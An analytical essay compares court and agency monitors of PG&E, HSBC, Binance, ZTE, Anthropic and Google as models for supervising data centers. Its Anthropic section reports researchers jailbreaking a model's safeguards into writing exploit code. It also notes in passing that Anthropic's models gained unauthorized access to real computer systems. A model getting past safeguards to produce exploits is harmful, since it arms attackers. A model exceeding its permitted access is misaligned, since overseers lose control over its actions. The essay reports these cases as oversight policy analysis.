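The CPUC also extended outside monitoring beyond probation by ordering PG&E to hire an independent safety monitor for five years, rejecting the company's request for a shorter term, according to RTO Insider's *independent safety monitor (ISM)*. Filsinger Energy Partners, a consulting firm, signed its contract on January 27, 2022, two days after probation ended. The firm covers gas and electricity, chooses what to examine in consultation with the CPUC, and publishes a report about every six months. No judge oversees its work, so it relies on the CPUC to act on its findings.

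Filsinger Energy Partners' *Annual Compliance Report* describes two other oversight jobs the firm has at PG&E. It observes the company for the governor's emergency office and checks whether PG&E keeps its promises to counties damaged by the Dixie Fire. Having one firm do all three jobs avoids duplicated work, but anything the firm overlooks may go unnoticed in all three.

PG&E's fire record is much better than it was during probation. Its equipment started 879 fires of all sizes in 2025, down from a peak of 1,382 in 2021, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). None of the 2025 fires burned more than 100 acres. From 2023 to 2025, fires from PG&E equipment killed or injured nobody and destroyed no buildings, though they damaged two. Milder weather may have helped in 2025, but the rate of fires has stayed near its record low since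 2022 even when adjusted for dangerous weather.

Some of this safety has come from measures that leave customers without power for longer. Filsinger reports that the faster cutoffs prevent about 65% of fires but cause larger outages. Excluding the days with the worst disruption, the average customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. PG&E still ranks in the worst quarter of American utilities on this measure.

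PG&E has continued to postpone maintenance. In 2023 and 2024 it spent about $357 million on emergency replacements at its substations, twice the approved amount. It spent about 35% less than planned on replacing switchgear, circuit breakers and batteries before they failed, including about $43,000 of the $6.9 million approved for new batteries. When Filsinger checked 400 structures with unfinished repairs, it referred 19 to PG&E, which decided that five needed faster action. The repair orders for all five dated from 2019 to 2021, when PG&E was on probation.

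Filsinger's five-year term is due to end in January 2027. PG&E can cut off power faster in the meantime, but replacing worn equipment will take until well after that date.

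## HSBC and Binance: monitors of customer screening

HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, and Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, broke laws that require financial companies to know their customers and report suspicious ones. Both kept operating under monitors. American officials have proposed similar screening and reporting duties for cloud companies, so these cases are close precedents for a monitor at a data center. Customer screening is harder to inspect than a factory or a power line because criminals try to look like ordinary customers.

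### HSBC's agreement with prosecutors

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that its controls against money laundering had been inadequate and that it had handled payments for customers in countries under American sanctions. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American bank. Lanny Breuer, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said HSBC had at least once told an Iranian bank how to format payment messages so they would not be blocked in the United States.

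HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. It also paid $665 million in civil penalties. HSBC could have lost its American banking charter if convicted, and British officials had warned U.S. authorities that a prosecution might unsettle the financial system.

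Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor who led the consulting firm Exiger, began work as HSBC's monitor in July 2013. The bank had branches in more than 70 countries, and he had to judge whether it was carrying out the reforms it had promised and whether its controls worked.

Cherkasky's reports are secret, but prosecutors summarized one for the court in April 2015, and HSBC described others to its investors. He thought the bank was improving too slowly, especially in its culture and compliance technology. Managers in its American investment bank had tried to fend off a critical internal audit. HSBC disclosed in early 2016 that he had found possible financial crime and doubted that the bank was on track to meet the agreed standard. He had not certified that it was carrying out the reforms.

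Prosecutors nevertheless let the agreement expire in December 2017 and dropped the charges. Cherkasky stayed on to do similar reviews of HSBC for the British regulator and the Federal Reserve.

In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked reports that banks had sent to the US Treasury about suspicious payments. Some came from HSBC during the monitor's time there and concerned WCM777, an $80 million Ponzi scheme. HSBC first reported payments to the scheme's Hong Kong accounts in October 2013, but the accounts kept operating until the spring of 2014, when American regulators sued the organizers. HSBC said it had always met its legal duty to report.

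HSBC may well have been right about that, because American law generally requires a bank to report a suspicious customer but not to close the account. An order for a data-center operator would need to specify when a suspicious customer loses access to the machines.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found broader faults and in December 2021 fined HSBC's British bank £63.9 million for weak transaction monitoring between 2010 and 2018. All of Cherkasky's work under the American agreement fell within that period. The bank had not properly tested its alert rules or checked that the data reaching them was complete and accurate. Cherkasky had rightly called progress slow, but his criticism did not get these basic problems fixed in time.

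### The fight over Cherkasky's report

John Gleeson, the federal judge in Brooklyn who approved HSBC's agreement, insisted on supervising how the parties carried it out. He ordered prosecutors to give him Cherkasky's first annual report, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. Hubert Dean Moore Jr., an HSBC mortgage customer, then asked to see it. In 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version and criticized the government for trying to keep the report sealed. The report stayed secret while HSBC and the government appealed, according to American Banker's *HSBC monitor report will remain sealed, appeals court rules*.

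HSBC and the Justice Department won their appeal in July 2017. The public has a right of access to documents that bear on a judge's work, and Gleeson thought the monitor's report qualified because the criminal case was still open in his court. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017) that he had no authority to supervise the agreement, so the report was irrelevant to anything he had to decide. According to the summary in Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), he had intruded on the executive branch's job of enforcing the law by taking on the role unasked. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) reports that the court also rejected the argument that the Speedy Trial Act gave him this authority, much as the *Fokker* court had a year earlier.

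The ruling depended on judges' limited power over deferred prosecution agreements, so it does not make every monitor's report secret. Filip's final report on PG&E became public because a judge was supervising the company's probation.

The government and HSBC argued for secrecy mainly on the grounds that employees would be less candid with a monitor if their words might be published, and that a detailed account of the bank's weaknesses would show criminals how to exploit them. Reports of suspicious activity are also confidential by law, partly so that customers do not learn that a bank has reported them.

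The public, however, could not judge whether HSBC had earned the dismissal of the charges against it, or whether prosecutors had ignored their own monitor. Judge Rosemary Pooler, who agreed with the ruling, suggested that Congress consider giving courts more power to review such agreements.

The risk of helping criminals justifies hiding the exact alert rules and any gap that is still open, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how many alerts were overdue two years ago or whether managers obstructed the monitor. Volkswagen had to publish its auditor's reports with business secrets removed, and a screening monitor could publish similarly redacted reports. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington told a lower court to reconsider whether the government could release parts of the HSBC report, in a freedom-of-information case brought by BuzzFeed News.

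### Binance's guilty plea and its two monitors

Binance pleaded guilty on November 21, 2023 to violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions law and to operating as an unregistered money transmitter, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). The Treasury said Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. The *Settlement Agreement* (2023) with OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, covers 1,667,153 apparent violations. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion in all.

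Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and chief executive, also pleaded guilty and resigned. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that Binance had promised to keep him out of its management until three years after a monitor was appointed.

Binance could keep operating abroad but had to leave the American market completely. The authorities probably had several reasons for not trying to close it. Binance is a Cayman Islands company with customers around the world, so an American court could not easily have shut it down. A sudden closure might also have trapped customers' money, as the collapse of its rival FTX had a year earlier. And the settlement gave the Treasury access to Binance's books and systems, which it would probably not have got from a company fighting it in court.

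Judge Richard Jones accepted Binance's plea deal in February 2024 but did not yet approve a monitor, CoinDesk (2024) reports. By May the government had chosen two monitors. Frances McLeod of Forensic Risk Alliance, a consulting firm, reports to the Justice Department and has a three-year term. Sharon Cohen Levin of Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, reports to FinCEN and has a five-year term.

Both monitors examine Binance's controls on money laundering and sanctions, but Levin also reviews past transactions for the Treasury. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) requires Binance to help her look for activity it should have reported, back to its launch in 2017. She can also question any employee about compliance, according to DL News. If Binance fails to cooperate, the Treasury can collect a further $150 million that it suspended in 2023. This threat is weak on its own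 because the sum is less than 4% of what Binance had already agreed to pay.

### The monitorships since 2025

Binance reportedly urged the Trump administration to end the monitorships or cut them back. In September 2025 prosecutors were discussing a deal that would let the company drop McLeod, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). President Trump pardoned Zhao the following month. Binance has also been an important backer of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

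No announcement of an early end to McLeod's work followed. In April 2026, Blumenthal (2026), the senior Democrat on a Senate investigations subcommittee, asked the Justice Department whether it had discussed ending the monitorship early. In September, Daodu (2026), in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, described Binance as still under a court-ordered monitor. McLeod's monitorship therefore appears to have continued, and would normally end in 2027.

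Levin's monitorship is due to last until 2029, and the Treasury has backed it more forcefully in 2026. The Information reported that the Treasury sent Binance a letter demanding that it comply with the monitoring program. According to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026), the Treasury asked for records and employee interviews to investigate possible sanctions violations. Binance said it was committed to cooperating with the monitor. But Casten and Meeks (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, cited reports that Binance had blocked many of Levin's earlier requests for information.

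Weiss (2026) notes in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* that neither monitor has commented publicly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the monitors missed the problems that journalists later reported, or found them and told the government in confidence.

### Iranian money after the plea

Binance's own investigators concluded that about $1.7 billion had moved through the exchange to an Iranian network, most of it in 2024 and 2025. About $1.2 billion of that passed through the account of one business partner, the Hong Kong payments company Blessed Trust. Binance then forced out several of the investigators, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished in 2026. Casten and Meeks attribute the whole $1.7 billion to Blessed Trust, apparently mistaking the total for its share.

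Another network belonged to Babak Zanjani, an Iranian financier. Accounts linked to him made about $850 million in transactions over two years. That figure counts both deposits and withdrawals, so perhaps half as much money passed through the accounts. In late 2024 Binance's systems raised an alert because someone was using the main account from Tehran. The account stayed open for more than a year afterward and set off a dozen more alerts.

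Binance denies breaking sanctions law, says it did not fire investigators for raising concerns, and has sued the *Journal*. In The Block's *Binance denies firing investigators over reported $1.7 billion crypto flows to Iran*, a spokesperson argued that the company's controls worked because it had detected and reported the suspicious activity. Binance apparently did detect suspicious activity in Zanjani's case, but according to the *Journal* it did not act on what it found.

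The Justice Department said in September 2026 that companies had used Binance to send $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). That month, prosecutors in Manhattan also asked a court to order the forfeiture of $61 million held at the exchange. In October, Tysen Duva, the head of the Criminal Division, confirmed that the department was examining whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement (FintecDaily, 2026, *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款*). He did not say that Binance had breached it, and the inquiry could end without charges.

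Some of the risk came from inside Binance. José David Roa Santana, an executive who oversaw part of its Latin American business, exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users whose transactions investigators linked to suspected drug trafficking. International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reports that Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it fired him and referred its findings to the Justice Department. He does not appear to face charges, and Binance's inquiry did not establish his motives.

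### How a monitor tests screening

Monitors usually start with a random sample of customer files and add more from risky groups, such as customers in countries with weak controls. A reviewer repeats the company's work on each file by checking the customer's identity, finding out who owns the business, and asking whether its activity fits its stated purpose. The failure rate in the random sample estimates the rate among all customers, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

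The estimate covers only the files on the list from which the monitor draws its sample. Just before the plea deal, a Binance compliance director told colleagues that they would need top executives' permission to see information on certain accounts, including those labeled "internal". The partner's account that moved $1.2 billion had that label. Binance says that a junior employee applied the label by mistake and that the restriction protected investigations. Either way, a monitor who sampled only the accounts open to ordinary compliance staff would have missed this account. A safer method is to build the list from the ledger that records every transaction.

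A monitor can test the alert system by rerunning past transactions through it, including some already known to be criminal. If the rules miss the criminal ones, the company has to fix the rules. Reviewers can also check transactions just below a rule's limit. If a rule flags transfers above $10,000, for example, they can examine a sample between $8,000 and $10,000. If many look suspicious, the limit is too high.

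The monitor first has to check that every transaction reaches the bank's monitoring system. TD Bank left most of its transaction volume out of its system, and better alert rules would not have caught anything in the payments it left out. Since 2017, New York's banking regulator has required banks to test their monitoring from end to end, including the data that goes into it.

Backlogs show whether a company has enough staff to review its alerts. If a system raises 1,000 alerts a day and staff can review 900, the backlog grows by 36,500 a year. HSBC's American bank had more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts in 2010. But staff can shrink a backlog by closing alerts without investigating them, so the monitor should reopen a random sample of closed ones. The monitor should also measure how long the company takes to restrict an account after a justified alert. Zanjani's account would have shown a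 long delay even if staff had reviewed every alert on the day it appeared.

### Customers behind intermediaries

A customer's file can be complete and accurate without showing who uses the account. Zanjani's main account belonged to the Dubai subsidiary of a company registered in London. His sister and his romantic partner held others. Comparing names with a sanctions list would not have caught him either, because the United States had removed him from its list in 2016 and did not put him back until January 2026.

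Binance's investigators linked five accounts by finding that the same devices had used them. A monitor can and should run that kind of search across the whole customer base, because reviewing files one at a time would rarely reveal the link. Replaying old transactions through the alert rules might not help either, because those rules tend to look for methods that somebody has already recognized.

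When money moves through intermediaries, a company's statistics can also make its controls look better than they are. Binance says that its direct exposure to the four largest Iranian exchanges fell by more than 97% between January 2024 and January 2026, from $4.19 million to about $0.11 million. Those figures exclude money that reached Iran through another company or a private wallet, which is how most of the disputed funds allegedly traveled. A monitor has to follow payments through several steps to find such flows, often with help from other companies. In January 2026 TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, proposed a joint investigation of money linked to Iran's central bank, and Binance declined.

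A data-center operator would face the same problem with resellers, which rent computing power from the operator and rent it out to their own customers. The operator could vet a reseller thoroughly and still not know who was training a model on the machines. The operator's monitor would need the right to see the reseller's customer records, and the operator would have to include that right in its reseller contracts before any inspection began.

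## ZTE and Anthropic: export-control suspensions and how they were lifted

The US Commerce Department can halt much of a company's business without going to court because it controls exports. In April 2018 it cut off American supplies to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had lied to the department. It restored the supplies about three months later, under an overseer with a ten-year term. In June 2026 the department barred foreigners from using the two newest models from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. It withdrew that order after 18 days without appointing an outsider to check whether Anthropic kept its promises.

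### ZTE's plea and the penalties held in reserve

From at least January 2010, ZTE bought American electronics and sent them to Iran through front companies, violating US sanctions. Its most senior managers designed the scheme. In March 2017, ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents. It paid $892 million to the Justice, Commerce and Treasury departments, a record for an export case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas in *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022). US District Judge Ed Kinkeade put the company on probation for three years under an independent monitor, who also had to produce three yearly audits for Commerce.

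Commerce suspended two more penalties, a $300 million fine and a seven-year denial order, which it could impose if ZTE broke its agreement with the department. The denial order would cut ZTE off from goods, software and technology under US export control. An agency can impose a suspended penalty quickly because the company has already accepted it, so the agency only has to decide that the company broke a condition.

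### The ban of April 2018

In November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE wrote to Commerce about how it was disciplining employees involved in the illegal exports. In March 2018 it admitted that both letters, which covered 39 employees, contained false statements. It had paid full bonuses to employees who took part and had not sent them letters of reprimand, according to Fortune (2018). Kinkeade later credited the court's monitor with identifying the failure. The first letter predated the 2017 settlement, so Commerce had settled partly on the basis of false information.

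The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, gave ZTE notice and a chance to respond, then activated the ban on April 15. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and software, and by early May it had ceased its major operations, Thompson Hine (2018) reports.

The ban stopped ZTE's business in about three weeks. About a week later, on May 13, President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business, and complained of "too many jobs in China lost". Trump was negotiating a trade deal with China at the time, and he acted against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials.

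### The June 2018 settlement

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, ZTE had to pay another $1 billion within 60 days and put $400 million in escrow at an American bank. ZTE gets the $400 million back if it keeps every condition for ten years. ZTE paid, and the Bureau lifted the ban in July. A new ten-year denial order replaced the old one and remained suspended.

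ZTE had 30 days to replace the boards of its two main companies. It also had to dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above, along with any other executive responsible for the violations or the false statements. Kinkeade later noted that the outgoing executives had weakened this purge by choosing their own successors.

The agreement also created a "special compliance coordinator", who is effectively a monitor. BIS chose the coordinator, whereas Abbott picked its own expert and Boeing proposed its own consultant. ZTE pays the coordinator and the coordinator's staff, which both sides expected to number at least six, but only BIS can remove the coordinator. ZTE may not hire the coordinator or the staff for five years after the order ends, compared with two years under the Justice Department's 2025 rules for monitors.

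The coordinator reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, at least quarterly in the first year and twice a year after that. ZTE must give the coordinator full access to staff, records, systems and buildings connected with export compliance. It must also supply regular accounts of its compliance spending, certified by its chief financial officer. If ZTE objects to the coordinator's actions, BIS settles the dispute.

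The agreement allows ZTE to claim that a document BIS requests contains Chinese state secrets. ZTE must then describe the document, so BIS would at least know what was being withheld, and promptly ask the Chinese government for permission to release it.

BIS holds nearly all the power under this agreement. It chose the overseer, settles disputes, decides whether ZTE has broken a condition and imposes the penalty. ZTE waived any right to appeal within the department if BIS activates the ban, and any right to challenge the agreement in court. Abbott gave the FDA similar control over its plant but can still go to a judge after complying.

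### Two overseers and the end of probation

The court's monitor stayed on alongside the coordinator. The agreement called for nine audits of ZTE's exports, three from the monitor and then six from the coordinator after the monitor left. In October 2018 Kinkeade found that ZTE had violated its probation by lying to the monitor and the government, and extended the term by two years, to March 2022.

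Cooperation improved for a while, and the monitor was able to audit ZTE's businesses around the world. Then in March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey. Prosecutors alleged that he and a professor had brought Chinese scientists to the United States on visas for research at Georgia Tech, when the scientists were actually coming to work at his laboratory. ZTE did not tell Kinkeade about the indictment.

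Around the same time, ZTE became less cooperative, and the monitor raised further concerns that it had not introduced compliance programs at every subsidiary, had failed to correct improper exports, and was relying on flawed or untested compliance software. These concerns related directly to the crime for which ZTE was on probation. But Justice Department lawyers told Kinkeade in February 2022 that they were not in a position to establish such violations, and that Commerce's coordinator was suitable to review them. The hearing in March 2022 dealt only with the visas.

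ZTE argued that a parent company could not be held responsible for its subsidiary's conduct. Kinkeade disagreed, partly because ZTE had promised in its plea agreement that its subsidiaries would commit no federal felonies either. A compute operator that runs its data centers through subsidiaries could make the same argument, so an order should name those subsidiaries.

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Judge Kinkeade found the visa allegation true but took no further action, because ZTE had already served the longest probation the law allowed for a felony. ZTE had also paid the maximum fine. Wilson reports that Kinkeade thought revoking probation would be futile and encouraged the government to bring new cases (*Judge Ends ZTE Sanctions Probation Despite Visa Concerns*, 2022). Marco Rubio, then a senator, quoted Kinkeade as summing up ZTE's compliance in one word, "sometimes" (Rubio, 2022).

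Having two overseers kept ZTE under supervision after probation ended, because the coordinator remained. But having a coordinator in place also gave the Justice Department a reason not to pursue the monitor's findings in open court. Outsiders cannot tell whether the coordinator followed up on those findings, because much of the criminal case is sealed and the 2018 agreement does not require anyone to publish the coordinator's reports.

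### Suspended sanctions as leverage

By 2022, Kinkeade had no penalties left to impose on ZTE, much as Alsup had none left for PG&E, but Commerce still had some. If ZTE breaks a condition before June 2028, BIS can take some or all of the $400 million, revoke ZTE's export licenses or impose the ten-year ban.

The money is the easiest of these for BIS to use. The bank must hand it over when BIS sends an activation order, so BIS doesn't have to sue for it. BIS can also take a small part for a small breach. The full sum is about a third of ZTE's 2024 profit, so losing it would hurt the company without closing it.

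The ban is much more powerful, which also makes it harder to use. It would hurt ZTE's American suppliers and its customers as well as ZTE, and all of them would have reason to lobby against it. Kinkeade accepted that the visa scheme ran until October 2018, four months into the new agreement. That agreement obliged ZTE to comply with its plea agreement and sentence, so BIS could have argued that ZTE had broken a condition. But according to The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*, ZTE was still buying from American chipmakers in December 2025, so BIS had evidently not restored the ban.

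According to the same Reuters report, which The Standard carried, the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere, and a settlement could cost the company more than $1 billion. Commerce was examining whether the suspected bribery breached the 2018 agreement. ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it was in "ongoing communications" with the Justice Department and would defend itself (Rubenfeld (2025), in *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*). The most recent suspected bribery dates from 2018, so a finding of breach may depend on whether it happened before or after ZTE signed the agreement that June.

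ZTE's case suggests that several suspended penalties of different sizes are more useful than a single very large one. For a compute operator, the penalties could start with the loss of money held in escrow, followed by a limit on new customers or machines, with a shutdown as the last resort.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

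Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models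 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)), but did not explain how.

He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a license for something. These letters take effect immediately, without a public rulemaking, and Commerce has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

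Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of the affected customers. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so an order about foreigners shut off access worldwide. Its older models stayed available as a fallback. Before restricting only some users of a data center, an agency would need to find out whether the operator can distinguish them from the rest.

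Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

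### What Anthropic promised and who would check

In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three promises: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the same three promises from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

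Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
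- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for companies that train the most capable models

The promises contain few measurable terms. Anthropic said it would investigate jailbreaks "quickly" and provide a "significant" amount of computing power, but gave no deadlines or quantities. Spencer Fane notes that the terms behind Lutnick's letter remain undisclosed. There is also no published definition of a breach, and no procedure for Anthropic to contest one. A court would struggle to enforce a consent decree with terms this vague.

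Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the published passages of Lutnick's letter names an outside party to verify the promises. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong, but it did not publish the test results. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it is part of the department that had imposed the ban and was negotiating its end.

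Anthropic invited outside researchers to report new jailbreaks. It later planned to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently review separate incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Neither step gave anyone the job of checking whether the company kept its promises to Commerce. ZTE, by contrast, has an overseer with a staff, a right to see its records and a duty to report on a schedule.

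The difference is partly justified. ZTE had admitted to felonies and then lied about its reforms. Export controls had not covered access to Anthropic's models before June 12, so the company had broken no export rule by offering it. Appointing a coordinator for ten years would have been out of proportion to one jailbreak. But someone independent could have tested the new classifier and published the results within weeks.

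### Security fix or unchecked power

The government presents the episode as a security problem that a reluctant company eventually fixed. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The outcome fits this account, since the controls were lifted after Anthropic built a filter for the reported technique and government researchers tested it. Anthropic had also treated Mythos as too dangerous for general release. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

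Anthropic's testing is evidence against the claim that the danger was grave. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported its position.

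Critics suspected that Anthropic's politics mattered more than the jailbreak. The administration had blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. However, Anthropic was not the only target. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers, and OpenAI agreed, though it was not under an order with criminal penalties as Anthropic was.

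The legal basis was also doubtful. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible, particularly for a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. He found it far less clear that the law covered all remote use.

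On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the order. The June 12 letter should have included the answer to the last question, because a company needs it to comply.

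The two readings are compatible. The jailbreak was real, and Anthropic fixed it. But the public evidence does not show why a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards justified barring every foreigner from Mythos 5 as well, or why the government needed to act within hours. Lutnick did not need an independent body's agreement to impose the controls, and he does not need it to bring them back.

### What a court order would have added

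To get a court order, the government would have needed to show that Anthropic had broken a law or was about to, and to present evidence of the danger. Anthropic could have shown the judge its tests of other models. The judge could have chosen a narrower remedy, such as requiring a fix by a set date while Fable 5 stayed online. A decree could also have put the promises in writing, appointed an independent tester, and set conditions for ending supervision. It would have bound the government too, so Commerce could not have rewritten the terms alone.

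Going to court would have taken more time, though perhaps less than officials might fear. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, or within hours in an emergency. An order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same period. The 18-day suspension would have fit within that extended limit. A negotiated decree takes longer, and court approval alone took a month for Musical.ly's.

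A full court case could take longer than the models stay in use. In one case over State Department export licenses, a company sued in 2005, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot because the department had dropped its policy of refusing such licenses. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive (The Next Web (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether using a model counts as an export.

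An agency that can suspend a service at once and lift the order before a judge rules may never have to defend the order in court. Congress could amend the bills now proposed to regulate such suspensions so that the agency can act first, but its order lapses after 14 days unless a judge confirms it. The government could still stop an urgent threat the same evening. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had its hearing by June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to customers he had approved.

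## Google: a court-ordered technical committee

In December 2025, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington ordered a Technical Committee of five outside experts as one of his remedies for Google's monopoly in online search. Google, which also builds AI models and runs data centers, must let the committee question its staff, use its systems and read its source code. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department, by contrast, came with no monitor from outside government.

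### The search case

The Justice Department and dozens of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024, after a trial, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in search and in the text ads that appear beside search results, mainly through exclusive distribution deals. In September 2025, after a second trial, on remedies, he limited the terms of those deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals and supply them with search results and ads. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying other companies to distribute its search engine.

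The remedies also cover AI. Chatbots had become a threat to search engines between the two trials, and Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to them, as he explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google wanted a narrow list of AI products, while the government's definition was broad enough to include AI features in Gmail and Photos. Mehta chose a definition that covers products that mainly answer questions on a wide range of topics, such as the Gemini app.

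Sharing search data raises technical questions that a judge can't easily answer. Search records can reveal people's identities, but removing too much detail could make the data useless to a rival. Somebody also has to decide whether each rival can keep the data safe. Mehta created the committee largely to advise on questions like these and to check what Google does.

### Who sits on the committee

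The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lets the Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member of the five-person technical committee. A majority of those three chooses the other two, so the governments' two nominees can outvote Google's. The Justice Department's choice chairs the committee. Each side can object to a candidate only for failing the eligibility rules, and Judge Mehta decides any dispute.

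Members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics or data security. Unless Mehta makes an exception, they cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, or have served as an expert in the case. They also cannot work for either during their term or for a year afterward. These bans are shorter than those for monitors in criminal cases, but they cover competitors as well as Google.

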